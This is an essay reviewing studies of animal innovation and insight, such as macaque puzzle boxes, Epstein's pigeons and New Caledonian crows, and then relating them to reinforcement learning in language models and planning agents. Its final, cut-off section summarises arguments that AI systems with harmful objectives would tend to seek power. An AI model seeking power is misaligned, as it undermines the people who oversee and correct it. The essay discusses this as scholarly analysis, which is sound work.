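Hubbard and McCowan (2025), in *Innovation, Inhibition and Flexibility in Rhesus Macaques (Macaca mulatta)*, tested 50 captive adult females with a box that had three doors, one with a hook, one with a sliding latch and one with a twisting latch. Twenty-one monkeys opened at least one door, and six mastered all three. Exploratory diversity was the main predictor of a monkey's innovation score. The expected score was about 28% higher for each additional kind of behaviour the monkey showed.

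Part of this relationship is built into the measure. Hubbard and McCowan's list of exploratory behaviours includes raising the hook, sliding the latch, twisting the latch and pulling the knob, which are the movements that open the doors. A monkey that opens a door therefore raises its diversity score. The hyena score is less vulnerable to this problem because its five categories are broad and it comes only from the first trial.

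In the macaque study, monkeys that spent longer in contact with the box also showed more kinds of behaviour, which helps explain why persistence and diversity are hard to separate. Persistence may have helped them indirectly, by giving them time to try more things. This need not be true of every animal, since some may persist with a single movement.

Elephants show a different pattern. *Persistence is key* reports that 8 of 14 captive Asian elephants opened all three compartments of a test device. More persistent elephants were more successful, but exploratory diversity did not predict how many compartments an elephant opened. For individual doors, success was associated with lower diversity. Sustainability Times reports that both persistence and exploratory diversity influenced success in wild Asian elephants, five of which opened all three kinds of compartment.

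Persistence is again the better predictor in several other animals. Huebner and Fichtel found that on their hardest task, successful and unsuccessful lemurs differed in persistence but not in how strongly they clung to old solutions. For *Grow up, be persistent, and stay focused* (2023), Harris, Wat and colleagues left food puzzles out overnight for 25 wild brushtail possums on a university campus in Sydney. Persistent possums were more likely to solve a puzzle on their first attempt. They also solved puzzles faster if their behaviour was less flexible.

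A simple calculation suggests how variety could help in one study and hinder in another. Suppose a box responds to only one of ten possible actions, and the right action is so fiddly that it works once in 20 tries on average. An animal that makes 20 tries with no idea what to do is better off varying its actions. If it repeats one action chosen at random, its chance of success is 0.1 × (1 − 0.95^20), or about 6%. If it tries every action twice, its chance is 1 − 0.95^2, or about 10%.

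Now suppose experience gives the animal a 50% chance of picking the right action at the start. If it sticks with its choice, its chance of success is 0.5 × (1 − 0.95^20), or about 32%. Trying everything twice still gives about 10%, so variety now lowers its chance of success. With 40 tries instead of 20, the chance is about 9% for sticking with a random choice, 19% for trying every action equally, and 44% for sticking with the informed choice. Persistence helps in all three cases, but variety helps only if the animal doesn't already have a good guess.

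This calculation doesn't account for animals learning as they go, but the hyenas behaved much as it predicts. In later trials, successful hyenas used fewer kinds of behaviour and opened the box faster, while unsuccessful ones kept exploring as before. A researcher who measured behavioural diversity only in experienced animals might therefore conclude that diversity was associated with failure.

These studies compared animals that succeeded with those that didn't, but did not make any animal more persistent or its behavior more varied. A strong or hungry animal might both work longer and open more doors, so a correlation cannot show whether persistence, strength or hunger was responsible.

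Van Horik and Madden varied whether a puzzle contained a reward. They gave pheasant chicks small puzzles with a mealworm inside, and the chicks that approached quickly and pecked persistently were more successful. In a control test of one puzzle, they put a worm beside the apparatus but none inside. Only 2 of the 20 chicks that took the free worm went on to solve the puzzle, compared with half of the chicks when there was a worm inside. The chicks were therefore working for the food and not just pecking at anything unfamiliar. They did not get better with practice, which suggests that success at these puzzles depended more on motivation than on learning.

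### Fear of new objects

In the hyena study, individuals that took longer to approach the puzzle box when it first appeared were less likely ever to open it. Benson-Amram and Holekamp treat this delay as a measure of neophobia, but a hyena might also approach slowly because it is not very hungry. The measures of delay and success come from the same experiment, so anything that affects interest in the box could produce the correlation.

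Rössler, O'Hara and colleagues (2025), in *Seizing opportunities*, measured neophobia separately in 11 captive Goffin's cockatoos, including Pipin, the bird that opened the five locks. On each test day, each bird first got a piece of cashew with nothing beside it, to check that it was willing to eat. Then the researchers put an unfamiliar object 15 cm from the nut and timed how long the bird took to reach the food. Each bird had ten trials with each of nine objects.

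Some birds were consistently more cautious than others, but their caution wore off quickly. By the third trial with an object, they fed about as fast as they did without it. The researchers later gave the same birds 20 different food puzzles arranged in a semicircle, after thoroughly accustoming them to the apparatus. Cautious birds were as willing as bold ones to engage with the puzzles and solved about as many.

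With only 11 birds, Rössler and colleagues could have missed a moderate effect, but they explain convincingly why their result differs from earlier work. They note that studies linking neophobia to poor problem-solving have typically taken both measures from one experiment, while studies with separate tests and a period of habituation have found no link. Neophobia probably delays an animal's first contact with a problem but has little influence on what the animal does afterwards. That delay could still determine which animals innovate when food spoils quickly or a competitor is about to arrive.

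The macaques had also encountered their box beforehand, with its doors open and a grape inside, and neophobia did not predict their success. Cooke and colleagues assumed, but did not test, that three trials were enough for the great tits to overcome any initial fear. A wild animal may get only one chance with a strange object.

### Does need drive innovation?

The necessity hypothesis holds that animals are more likely to innovate when resources are scarce. The great tit experiment supports it directly, because the researchers controlled hunger and hungry birds solved more openings. But both groups were well looked after. The hungry birds had missed only an hour of feeding, and the others had just eaten a treat, so the result may show only that full birds try less. The experiment didn't test prolonged shortage, and a starving animal might stick to the few food sources it can rely on.

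Most other tests of the hypothesis use social rank in place of hunger. Low-ranking animals often lose familiar food to stronger rivals, so they should have more reason to look for alternatives. The evidence is mixed. In *Characterizing innovators*, Prasher, Evans and colleagues (2019) cite studies in which low-ranking chimpanzees, meerkats and great tits innovated more, and others that found no effect of rank in pigeons or hyenas. Hubbard and McCowan also found no effect in macaques, but they knew the rank of only half their animals.

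Prasher and colleagues' own experiment had the opposite result. They caught 70 black-capped chickadees around Ottawa and tested each bird alone on two tasks, pulling a lever and ripping paper off a dish. After releasing the birds, they worked out the ranks of some of them by recording which chickadees displaced others at feeders. Dominant birds did better at pulling the lever, especially if they came from rural sites. Rank had no clear effect on ripping paper.

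The researchers advise caution about the lever result because the interaction between rank and habitat was significant only after they excluded one influential bird. Age may explain the result better than rank. Dominant chickadees tend to be adults, and when the researchers replaced rank with age and sex in the analysis, adults outperformed juveniles. Adults have handled more objects and may recognise sooner which part of a device to pull.

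The lever test was also a weak test of need. The chickadees had not gone without food, and a dish of seeds stayed in the cage throughout, though they could get worms only from the device. For the paper task, the researchers withheld food from all the birds, for 30 minutes before one trial and overnight before the other, so the experiment cannot show what hunger contributed.

Chickadees that pulled the lever were no more likely than the rest to rip the paper. This makes it risky to call an animal innovative because it solved a single puzzle, and it may help explain why studies of rank disagree, since each uses its own device.

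Rank is also a poor proxy for hunger because it affects what an animal dares to do. *Persistence and conspecific observations improve problem-solving abilities of coyotes* reports that in one group, dominant coyotes spent about 16% of each trial working on the problem, while subordinates spent less than 2% and were slower to approach the apparatus. Subordinates may well have needed the food more, but an animal that expects to lose whatever it finds has little to gain from working for it. Company can also have the opposite effect. Prasher and colleagues describe a study in which less competitive great tits were more likely to pull a string for food when tested with another bird, but not when tested alone.

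The evidence on body condition is no clearer. Thin animals might innovate more because they presumably need food more, but body condition made no difference in the hyenas, and Cooke and colleagues describe the wider evidence as inconclusive. A rival hypothesis predicts the opposite, that animals in good condition innovate more because they have energy to spare. Together, the two hypotheses can explain almost any correlation with body condition after the fact. Researchers could test them better by changing how much the animals eat and predicting the result in advance.

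A 2019 meta-analysis by Amici, Widdig and colleagues pooled studies of individual differences in innovation during foraging tasks, controlling for the evolutionary relationships between species. It found no clear support for the idea that animals innovate when they have energy to spare, or that poor competitors innovate because they have to. Innovation was more common in older animals, in the larger sex, and in animals that explored more or were more attracted to new things. The strength of these effects differed between wild and captive animals.

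A meta-analysis can average out the quirks of single puzzles, but its evidence is still correlational. The finding about age is consistent with the chickadee results and with the idea that a larger repertoire makes innovation easier. But older animals are often also bigger, stronger and higher in rank. To test whether experience itself makes the difference, researchers have to control what each animal learns before it meets the problem.

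## Animals whose training history is known

At the end of the nineteenth century, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike shut cats in wooden cages whose doors opened when the cat pulled a loop of string. As Rodrigues, Kirkman and colleagues recount in *Pigeons, portals, and Pacman* (2026), a cat first tried to squeeze between the bars, or bit and clawed at them, and eventually clawed the loop by chance. Over repeated trials it spent less time on the bars and got out sooner. Thorndike concluded that animals find solutions by trial and error, and that each success makes the same response more likely.

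Wolfgang Köhler, a German psychologist who studied chimpanzees on Tenerife, thought this test was unfair to the cats because they could not see how the string worked the door and could only stumble on the answer. He gave his chimpanzees problems in which everything they needed was in view. *'Insight' in the pigeon* (Epstein, Kirshnit and colleagues, 1984) describes one in which he put a banana out of reach in a corner of the room and a small wooden crate about 2.5 metres away. All six chimpanzees jumped for the banana and failed to reach it. One paced for several minutes, then suddenly moved the crate to within half a metre of the spot below the banana, climbed on it and jumped. Köhler called this insight, by which he meant a complete solution that appears all at once and fits the whole situation.

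However, Cook and Fowler (2013), in *"Insight" in pigeons*, point out that little was known about what these chimpanzees had done with boxes before. A chimpanzee that had dragged boxes around and climbed on them would already have learned both parts of the solution. The pause before the solution is also ambiguous, because the chimpanzee may have been thinking or its urge to jump may have been wearing off.

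In 1945 the psychologist Herbert Birch tested how experience affected problem solving in six young chimpanzees raised in a laboratory. He put food out of their reach and provided a stick that could rake it in. Only two of them succeeded, and one of those already used sticks habitually. Birch then let the chimpanzees play with sticks for three days. When he repeated the test, all of them solved it quickly. He had no comparison group that went without sticks, so a second encounter with the problem may have helped too, but the size of the change makes experience with sticks the likelier explanation. However, Luciano (1991), in *Problem Solving Behavior*, cites later research in which general experience did not enable chimpanzees to solve such a problem.

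### Pigeons, a box and a banana

Epstein and colleagues taught pigeons the specific skills that Köhler's problem requires, whereas Birch had not controlled what his animals learned from the sticks. Some of the pigeons were not taught one skill or another. Pigeons don't normally push objects towards targets or climb on objects to reach things, so the researchers could be fairly sure that these skills came from the training. *Columban Simulation Project 2.0* explains that the experiment was part of a larger project by Robert Epstein and the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who wanted to reproduce with pigeons several findings that seemed to show advanced abilities in chimpanzees.

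The full training had three parts. In the first, a pigeon learned to push a small cardboard box towards a green spot at the base of the wall. The researchers rewarded aimless pushes at first, then only pushes towards the spot, and gradually increased the distance. They also moved the spot around, and when it was absent they gave no food for pushing, until the bird stopped pushing without it. The banana, a 7 cm model, was never present during this part. For the three birds with the clearest results, it took one, four and eight weeks.

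Over the same period, the bird learned to climb onto the box, which was now fixed in place, and peck the banana hanging above it. Pecking at the box earned nothing. Finally, the researchers occasionally left the bird alone with the banana out of reach until the bird stopped flying or jumping at it.

In the test, the banana hung 41 cm above the floor, the movable box stood elsewhere, and there was no green spot. Three birds behaved almost identically. Each stretched towards the banana and looked back and forth between it and the box. Then the bird rather suddenly began to push the box towards the banana, correcting its course, stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked. According to Cook and Fowler, all three took less than two minutes. A fourth bird took 24 minutes, apparently because of the bright lights installed for filming. It solved the problem within four minutes after the researchers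 dimmed them.

The other seven pigeons had incomplete training:

- Two had learned to peck the banana but not to climb. They stretched towards it for a few minutes and gave up.
- Two had learned to climb and peck but not to push. Neither pushed the box.
- Two had learned to climb, peck and push, but not to push towards anything. They shoved the box around the chamber, and after more than 14 minutes one of them stopped in the right place, climbed up and pecked.
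- One had all the skills but had not learned to stop flying at the banana. It jumped and flew for several minutes, then solved the problem after about seven.

Each of these groups had only one or two birds, but the birds' failures closely matched the skills they had not been taught. The successful sequence was new by the narrowest baseline for novelty, which counts only behaviour that rewards have strengthened, because no bird had earned food by pushing the box towards the banana. Epstein (1987) later taught one pigeon to open a door as well, in *Spontaneous Interconnection of Four Repertoires*. When he put the box behind the door, the bird rapidly combined all four skills.

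### How the pieces could join up

Epstein and colleagues explain the order of the steps by automatic chaining, in which each action creates the situation that sets off the next. Because the banana is out of reach, the bird gradually stops trying to get it and turns to the box. Pushing the box eventually brings it under the banana. The bird now sees what it saw when it learned to climb and peck, so it climbs and pecks, even if it never planned the sequence.

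Chaining actions automatically could save an animal a lot of searching. Kolodny, Edelman and Lotem (2015) note in *Evolved to adapt* that six possible actions can make more than 1,200 four-step sequences (6⁴ = 1,296), few of which would be useful. An animal that chains its actions doesn't have to choose among these sequences, because what it sees at each step favours one action over the others.

Automatic chaining does not explain why the pigeons pushed the box towards the banana. Epstein and colleagues propose functional generalization, treating one thing like another because both have served the same role, even though they look different. The green spot and the banana had both led to food, so the banana could replace the spot as a target for pushing. Their best evidence comes from pigeons that had learned to push the box to the spot but not to peck the banana. In the test, these birds did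 not aim the box at the banana until the researchers had also taught them to peck it. But the researchers were unsure of this explanation, and mention that the habit of pecking the banana may simply have added to the tendency to push in its direction.

Luciano tested functional generalization by changing the role of the spot. She trained two pigeons to push the box away from it. If the banana takes over the role of the spot, these birds should push the box away from the banana, which would keep them from reaching it.

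One bird did, five times in one trial and twice in another. This is strong evidence against the idea that pigeons push the box because they see that it would help. The other bird pushed the box around but never consistently towards or away from the banana. Both tests came before the birds had learned to climb, so they concern only the direction of pushing.

Luciano's other three pigeons learned to push towards the spot. One of them solved the full problem at its first attempt, although Luciano had never trained it to stop flying at the banana. The other two also had all the necessary skills by the end, but neither solved the problem. They kept leaving the box short of the banana. In these experiments, animals that lacked a necessary skill almost never solved the problem, and some that had them all also failed.

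One bird showed no functional generalization at all. Luciano suggests that the spot and the banana may not have been similar enough in function for this bird. The pigeons had earned food by pecking the banana, but during the pushing training they could respond to the spot by either pecking it or merely facing it. This bird had pecked the spot in only 28% of its rewarded sequences, compared with 48% to 83% for the others. Luciano proposed this explanation after seeing the results of five pigeons, so it needs a separate test.

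### A useful box and a useless one

Cook and Fowler looked for signs that pigeons understand what the box is for. They first repeated the original experiment with two birds. One solved the problem in 166 seconds. The other pushed the box around for 20 minutes without success, because the researchers had rewarded it as soon as the box reached the target and had never taught it to stop pushing when there was no target. After six sessions of corrected training, it solved the problem in 128 seconds.

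The new test used two blue boxes, one with a flat top and the other with a funnel and metal projections that made it almost impossible to stand on. The pigeons had learned to push both boxes to a target and had earned food with both. A bird that understood the problem should choose the flat box, while one that was only chaining learned behaviours should push either box.

The first pigeon, which had solved the single-box problem in 166 seconds, moved both boxes for about ten minutes in each of two tests and never reached the banana. The second reached it in all three of its two-box tests but did not choose well between the boxes. In one test, it moved the useless box 302 cm and the useful one 183 cm. With only the flat box available, it took 24 seconds to reach the banana. It could tell the boxes apart, since it quickly learned to move only the useless one when doing so earned food.

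The pigeons had learned to stand on boxes of other colours, never on the blue ones. Cook and Fowler accept that practice on the flat blue box might have helped, but they think this supports their conclusion, because an animal that understood flat surfaces would not need the practice. The mere presence of a second box may also have distracted the birds. The experiment used two birds, too few to rule this out, but it provides no evidence that the earlier solutions depended on understanding.

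### The video-game experiment

Rodrigues and colleagues moved the problem to a touchscreen so that a computer could record every step. Eight homing pigeons learned to move a Pac-Man figure by pecking small circles around it, and got grain when the figure reached a picture of a banana. Later they had to steer it around barriers. Two birds dropped out after failing to learn basic steering, one could not cope with a single barrier, and two more struggled with double barriers. Only three, Herriot, Wario and Yoshi, went on to the tests. They averaged about 92 sessions each.

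In a separate phase, these three birds learned to use portals, which carried the figure from one side of the screen to the other. The target was a green dot, and the banana never appeared. The portal was necessary on about 30% of trials and a detour on the rest. By the end, the birds made the right first move on 61% of trials, compared with 30% by chance, so they had learned when to use the portals, but not reliably.

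The test session combined the banana, barriers and portals for the first time. In the first three puzzles, a wall cut the screen in two and only the portals led to the banana. In the fourth, the portals were useless. In the fifth, the portal and the way around a barrier were equally short. These were the results at each bird's first attempt:

| Puzzle | Herriot | Wario | Yoshi |
|---|---|---|---|
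| 1. Portal needed | Solved with 2 wrong moves | Solved with 4 wrong moves | Solved with 1 wrong move |
| 2. Portal needed, sides swapped | Lingered in a corner, went through the portal, came back, then solved it | Solved in the fewest possible steps | Paused for 24 seconds, then solved it almost perfectly |
| 3. Portal needed, behind a barrier | Solved after starting towards the banana | Solved after going to the corner nearest the banana | Solved after starting towards the banana |
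| 4. Portal useless | Avoided the portals, with 8 extra steps | Avoided the portals, with 6 extra steps | Used portals 11 times, with 34 extra steps |
| 5. Either route | Used the portal | Used the portal | Used the portal |

Rodrigues and colleagues interpret the birds' performance on the first three puzzles as insight of the kind that Köhler and Epstein reported. They explain it by the same two processes: functional generalization from the dot to the banana and automatic chaining of the separate skills. The birds did far better than a simulated player that moved at random. Their extra steps did not decrease significantly when they repeated puzzles 1 to 4, which suggests they were not gradually learning the answers during the session.

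The evidence for generalization is weaker than it looks in the table. Each bird got food for reaching the banana in puzzle 1, so by puzzle 2 it had already been rewarded for taking a portal to a banana. Only three attempts, one per bird, came before any such reward.

A bird that was simply attracted to portals would also do well in the first three puzzles, so puzzle 4 is the important control. Its results are mixed. Herriot and Wario avoided the portals at their first attempt but got stuck going through them at their second, while Yoshi got stuck at the first and avoided them at the second. Over the whole session, Herriot avoided them in 7 of 10 attempts, Wario in 9 of 11 and Yoshi in 6 of 8. The pigeons evidently had some grasp of when portals were useful, but the portals also attracted them, as things associated with food often do.

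All three birds had the same training, so the experiment cannot show which parts of it they needed. Epstein and colleagues could show this because they had left skills out of some birds' training. The experiment's main advance is in measurement, and future studies could compare birds with different training.

### Where and when the skills were learned

Other experiments suggest that the circumstances of training affect whether animals combine their skills. *New Caledonian crows can interconnect behaviors learned in different contexts* (Neves Filho, Knaus and Taylor, 2019) describes two experiments in which capuchin monkeys learned to join two pieces into a longer tool and, separately, to rake in food. Monkeys that learned both skills in their living quarters combined them there. Those that learned to rake in their living quarters but to join pieces in a test chamber failed to do so. The failure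 is weak evidence, since *Insight in Capuchin-Monkeys (Sapajus spp.) with Different Contexts of Training* reports on only two animals.

The amount of practice on each skill can affect how sudden a solution looks. Capuchins that had equal numbers of sessions on joining and raking solved the combined problem, but not suddenly. Others that had more sessions on one skill than the other solved it suddenly. If the training schedule can produce suddenness, which Köhler considered a sign of insight, then suddenness is poor evidence of a special kind of thinking.

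Failing a test can also interfere with solving it later. Neves Filho and colleagues describe rats that had to dig for a hidden tunnel and then climb stairs to food. Rats that had learned both skills beforehand could solve the problem. Four others learned one skill, failed the test, and then learned the second. Only one of them later solved it, and it did so gradually.

The same researchers gave New Caledonian crows a harder problem. A crow had to open a cloth door, fly into another cage, get a stone out of a box, bring it back and drop it down a tube to release food. This took six behaviours. Each crow had learned only three or four of them, in different places and for different rewards. Neither of the crows that had learned three solved the problem. One of the crows that had learned four did, and the others in that group succeeded after learning to search for stones. Unlike the monkeys and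 rats, these crows combined skills from different settings and recovered from failure. But they had lived in the wild and taken part in experiments on tool use, so their histories are less completely known than those of the pigeons.

von Bayern, Heathcote and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Experience in Problem Solving and Innovative Tool Use*, asked what a crow needs to learn before it will drop stones. Food sat in a transparent box on a platform that collapsed when something heavy fell on it. After checking that the crows did not already drop stones into holes, the researchers trained some to do it. Others learned only that the platform could collapse, by pushing it with their beaks. Both groups later solved the problem with stones.

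The second group had never practised the action the solution required, so their success is harder to explain as a chain of trained behaviours than the pigeons' was. Taylor (2020) notes that two hypotheses can account for it, one being that the crows understood something about force. A simpler possibility is that they had learned that contact with the platform brought food, and used a stone to make contact when their beaks could no longer reach. Even so, what counts as a relevant skill matters, because knowing how a device works can apparently substitute for practising the solution.

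### Do these results explain insight away?

Epstein and colleagues argued that ordinary learning had produced their pigeons' behaviour, without denying that it showed insight. The behaviour was sudden, direct and continuous, as Köhler required of insight. They added that chimpanzees and children have probably had similar experiences before they solve similar problems. Epstein (1985) went further in *Animal Cognition as the Praxist Views It*, treating behaviour as a subject for study in its own right, with a formal theory meant to predict intelligent performances in people too.

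The pigeons' behavior shows that a sudden solution alone is not enough to infer reasoning. Köhler's chimpanzees may still have solved the problem differently, because two species can reach the same solution in different ways. Cook and Fowler's two-box test could help, since it separates animals that choose a useful means from those that use whatever has earned food. Cook and Fowler propose giving such tasks to other birds, and think parrots and members of the crow family may do better than pigeons.

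Osuna-Mascaró and Auersperg (2021), in *Current Understanding of the "Insight" Phenomenon Across Disciplines*, argue that a solution can involve both learning and insight. Researchers who study people, they argue, treat insight as compatible with previously learned associations, especially weak or distant ones that a more obvious idea has blocked. Researchers who study animals have tended to define insight as excluding associative learning, and have sometimes assumed insight when they saw no gradual learning. On this view, the pigeon experiments identify some of the earlier learning from which a sudden solution can form.

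Their review also gives a reason why a larger repertoire may not always help. Practice supplies the parts of a solution, but practicing one use of an object can also make another use harder to find. The psychologist Karl Duncker gave people a candle, matches and a box of tacks, and asked them to fix the candle to a wall. The solution is to tack the box to the wall as a shelf. When people had first used such objects in the normal way, fewer of them found the unusual use. Great apes have similar trouble with familiar tools.

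Shupe (2024) argues in *The irreconcilability of insight* that research on animals and research on people are about different phenomena. Psychologists usually identify human insight by a sudden change in how someone sees the problem, often after getting stuck, and above all by the "aha" feeling that people report. Animals cannot report a feeling, so researchers look for solutions that associative learning does not seem to explain. A person could have an "aha" experience that depends on association, and an animal could reason steadily to an answer without having one. Shupe recommends describing the animal cases as means–end reasoning (working out which action will lead to a goal) where the evidence supports it. This is sensible because a two-box test can provide evidence of such reasoning, but no test of a pigeon's behaviour can show whether it felt surprised.

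Researchers also disagree about how much trial and error can achieve. The biologist Daniel Sol has argued that animals innovate through general traits that evolved for other purposes, such as persistence and attraction to new things. Gabora and Ranjan (2014), in *Can Sol's Explanation for the Evolution of Animal Innovation Account for Human Innovation?*, reply that these traits are necessary for human innovation but not sufficient, since people also use strategy, logic and intuition. They propose that human innovation also requires the ability to build complex thoughts out of simple ones, and to switch between focused and wide-ranging thought when current methods are working badly. They call the first ability chaining, but it differs from the automatic chaining seen in the pigeons.

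The direct support Gabora and Ranjan offer comes from simulated societies in which agents' ideas improved more when the agents had these abilities. They advise caution in applying such a simple model to the real world. Their objection to Sol is still reasonable, and Epstein's pigeons suggest that trial and error does not fully explain animal behavior either. The successful birds had learned each skill through weeks of rewarded attempts, but they did not try one combination after another before finding the one that worked.

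## What theory predicts about trained agents

Epstein's pigeons had to push the box at least once before anyone could reward them for pushing it. Trained agents face the same constraint, and *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) states it as a theorem about language models.

### What is never tried

The argument has three premises:

1. Reinforcement learning starts from the base model.
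2. Each update depends only on responses that the current model produces.
3. A response with probability zero never appears, so no update can raise its probability.

If all three hold, the response's probability stays at zero however long training lasts and however well the response would have scored. Even with unlimited attempts, the trained model could never solve a problem that its base model had no chance of solving.

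Wu and colleagues concede that probabilities of exactly zero rarely occur, because the formula that turns a language model's scores into probabilities always gives a positive number. In practice, they therefore treat a solution as out of reach if its probability is below a small cut-off. They calculate that if training never directly reinforces a response, its probability can grow by a factor of at most e^(2*ηTK*), where *η* is the step size, *T* is the length of the response in tokens and *K* is the number of updates.

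They consider this growth harmless because any fixed multiple of a vanishingly small number is still vanishingly small. But with a step size of 0.0001, 100 tokens and 1,000 updates, the factor is e^20, or about 485 million. The bound would allow a one-in-a-million response to become certain, so it does not support the practical version of the theorem.

A more basic problem is that the proof assumes a response's probability stays at zero if the response never appears. This would be true if the model stored a separate number for each response in a table. But in a neural network, the same weights contribute to many responses, so rewarding one behaviour can change the probability of another that the model has never tried.

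Suppose an agent picks a tool (hand or stick) and a door (front or back), with separate weights for the two choices. The stick works at the front door, and the hand works only at the back. At first the agent picks the stick once in 100 attempts and the back door once in 100, so it takes the stick to the back door once in 10,000. Rewarding the two successes makes both the stick and the back door more common. Once the agent picks each of them one time in ten, it takes the stick to the back door once in 100 attempts, a hundredfold increase that doesn't depend on having tried the combination before.

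Functional generalization in pigeons may be a similar effect, since food earned with the green spot apparently changed what the birds did with the banana. But sharing weights doesn't guarantee that the untried behaviour is useful. Using the stick becomes more common at the back door even if it doesn't work there. Training can also make a good untried strategy less likely if it resembles one that failed. The outcome depends on what the network treats as similar, which the theorem doesn't address.

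A weaker version of the argument, that training favours options that were already likely, is more convincing. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) explains that the expected reinforcement of an option is proportional to its current probability. If one successful route appears in 20% of attempts and another in 0.2%, the first gets about 100 times as much reinforcement. When training penalises a wrong choice, most of the probability removed from that choice also goes to options that were already likely. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that training tended to lower the probability of correct answers that were unlikely to begin with.

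Rare strategies should therefore become more frequent mainly where the common ones fail. Under the method that Abdulsalam and colleagues used, a single success in eight attempts scores about +2.6, while two successes score about +1.7 each. But if a strategy appears in only 1 in 1,000 attempts on average and nothing else works, more than 99% of groups of eight contain no success and so provide no training signal.

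Wu and colleagues found a few solutions that appeared only after training. They suggest that in some of these cases, the base model could already perform the individual operations but rarely combined them correctly.

### How skills shorten the search

Suppose a problem needs six particular steps in order, and an agent has ten possible actions at each step. If it picks at random, it produces the right sequence once in 10⁶, or 1,000,000, tries. If the agent also has two macros, one for the first three steps and one for the last three, it has twelve options but needs to choose correctly only twice, so it succeeds once in 12², or 144, tries.

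This assumes that the agent has the right macros. If the solution is a six-step sequence that the macros don't cover, they only add useless options, and the agent needs 12⁶, or about 3 million, tries on average. Having more macros also slows the search. With 100 macros, two of them useful, the agent needs 110², or 12,100, tries on average. With 990 macros, it has 1,000 options and needs a million tries, the same as with no macros.

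The calculation also assumes that the agent picks evenly among its options, but practice leads an agent to favour some over others. Suppose an agent with the two useful macros picks one of its other ten options 99% of the time and divides the remaining 1% evenly among the rest. It then picks each useful macro once in 1,100 choices and both in the right order once in about 1.2 million tries, which is worse than having no macros and no favourite. Duncker's experiment with the tack box may show a similar effect in people.

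In *Intentions and Creative Insights*, Colin (2020) tested reinforcement-learning agents on a simulated version of Epstein's pigeon experiment. Practice on earlier tasks made learning considerably faster, as the search argument predicts. But a hierarchical agent, designed to use multi-step routines as well as single actions, did not show the insight-like behaviour Colin expected, so having routines available was evidently not enough to produce it.

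Random search also ignores what an agent can learn from partial success. Barzilai, Wolf and Basri (2026), in *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?*, asked when a model that already has the necessary skills can learn to combine them if only the final answer earns a reward. In their mathematical model, the system picks one skill at each step. For each skill and step, they compare two chances of success:

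ρ = P(success if the model uses the skill at this step) / P(success if it does not).

On average, training makes the skill more common at that step if ρ is greater than 1 and less common if ρ is less than 1. Suppose attempts with the skill succeed 30% of the time and attempts without it succeed 20%. Then ρ is 1.5 and the skill spreads, even though nobody rewards the step itself.

If every correct step improves the chance of success by at least a fixed proportion, the training time that Barzilai and colleagues guarantee is enough grows roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the number of steps roughly quadruples that time. In the random search with ten actions, by contrast, going from six steps to twelve multiplies the number of tries by a million.

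In some problems, getting one step right barely raises the chance of a correct answer. In one example from Barzilai and colleagues, the model reads a row of numbers, each 1 or −1, and has to multiply a hidden selection of them. Any wrong selection still gives the right answer half the time, so correctly including or omitting one number helps only if the model gets all the others right too. With 20 numbers and a model that starts by guessing, getting one number right raises the chance of success from 50% to about 50.0001%. Training time can then grow exponentially with length. Barzilai and colleagues doubt that this is typical of the reasoning problems people give to language models, where a wrong step usually makes a correct answer less likely.

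Training can also settle on an inferior strategy because the model rarely uses the parts of a better one together. In another example, a model picks 1 or 2, then picks again. Two 1s always succeed, two 2s succeed on half the problems, and a mixed pair always fails. Let *p* be the model's initial probability of picking 1 each time. If it picks 1 first, its chance of success is *p*, because it needs another 1. If it picks 2 first, its chance is (1 − *p*)/2. The two chances are equal when *p* is 1/3. A model that starts above 1/3 learns the perfect solution, but one that starts below it learns to pick 2 and stays at a 50% success rate.

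Barzilai and colleagues assume that the skills exist from the start and that training changes only how often the model selects them. They also assume that learning to use a skill at one step does not affect its use at other steps. Real networks share weights across steps, so a model may learn a combination of skills faster than this theory predicts, or use a skill where it doesn't belong.

### Habit and planning

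An agent that can predict what its actions will do may not need to try a strategy before choosing it. Researchers express this idea as a difference between model-free and model-based learning. In simple cases, a model-free agent keeps an estimate of how well each action has worked in each situation, and adjusts it after every attempt:

new estimate = old estimate + α × (result − old estimate),

where α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the adjustment. A model-based agent instead learns what each action leads to and how much each outcome is worth. It calculates the value of an action by looking ahead.

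Suppose the imaginary robot that has to leave a room with the lights off has never pushed the box onto the light switch. A simple model-free robot's estimate for that push is still at its starting value, say 0. A model-based robot may know that boxes move when pushed and that a weight holds the switch down. It can then predict that the push will turn the lights off and let it leave two moves later for a reward of 1. If each move of delay reduces a reward's value by a tenth, the push is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 before the robot has ever tried it.

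Psychologists use outcome devaluation to look for this difference in animals. In 1981 Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson reported experiments in which rats pressed a lever for one food and received another for free. They then made each rat ill after it ate one of the two foods. When the rats were allowed to press the lever again, they received no food, so they could not learn anything new about what pressing would bring. Rats that had been put off the lever's food pressed less than rats that had been put off the free food. A pure habit would not have changed, because illness had never followed the pressing itself.

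Adams later found that rats with much more practice kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. Long training may therefore make an animal less sensitive to what its actions achieve, although researchers have had trouble producing the same effect in people.

An agent running on habit can produce a new means to a goal. If automatic chaining explains Epstein's pigeons, they produced a new sequence from old habits without planning it. A model-free network can also give a high value to an untried action because it resembles one that worked. But a habit cannot respond to a change in what an action leads to, or in how much the outcome is worth, before the agent has experienced the change. Success at the first attempt is therefore weaker evidence of planning than a change of behaviour after devaluation.

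Planning has limits too. One of the simulated agents that Collis and colleagues built could look ahead but still had to find the compound tool by exploring. A planner that looks six steps ahead, with ten possible actions at each step, also has a million sequences to consider unless it has macros or some other way to narrow them down. An agent loses less by imagining a failure than by actually failing, but a planner still benefits from a good repertoire.

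The training method doesn't determine whether the resulting agent can plan. The algorithm that trained the string-rewriting model is model-free, since it only reinforces what worked. But a language model trained this way can write out the consequences of deleting a file before deciding whether to do it, and there is evidence that some networks trained with model-free methods plan internally. An agent that plans could choose a strategy that training had never rewarded.

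### Means that serve most goals

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that capable agents will tend to adopt means that serve almost any goal. Joseph Carlsmith argues in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so an AI system with a harmful objective will have an incentive to seek power by default. He also considers the reply that training AI systems not to seek power may not be very hard if developers try, and that evolution never tried to do this with humans.

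*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019), by Alexander Turner and colleagues, formalizes the thesis. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals and represents each goal as a reward function, which assigns a number to each state of the world. An agent "tends" to take an action if that action is optimal for most reward functions.

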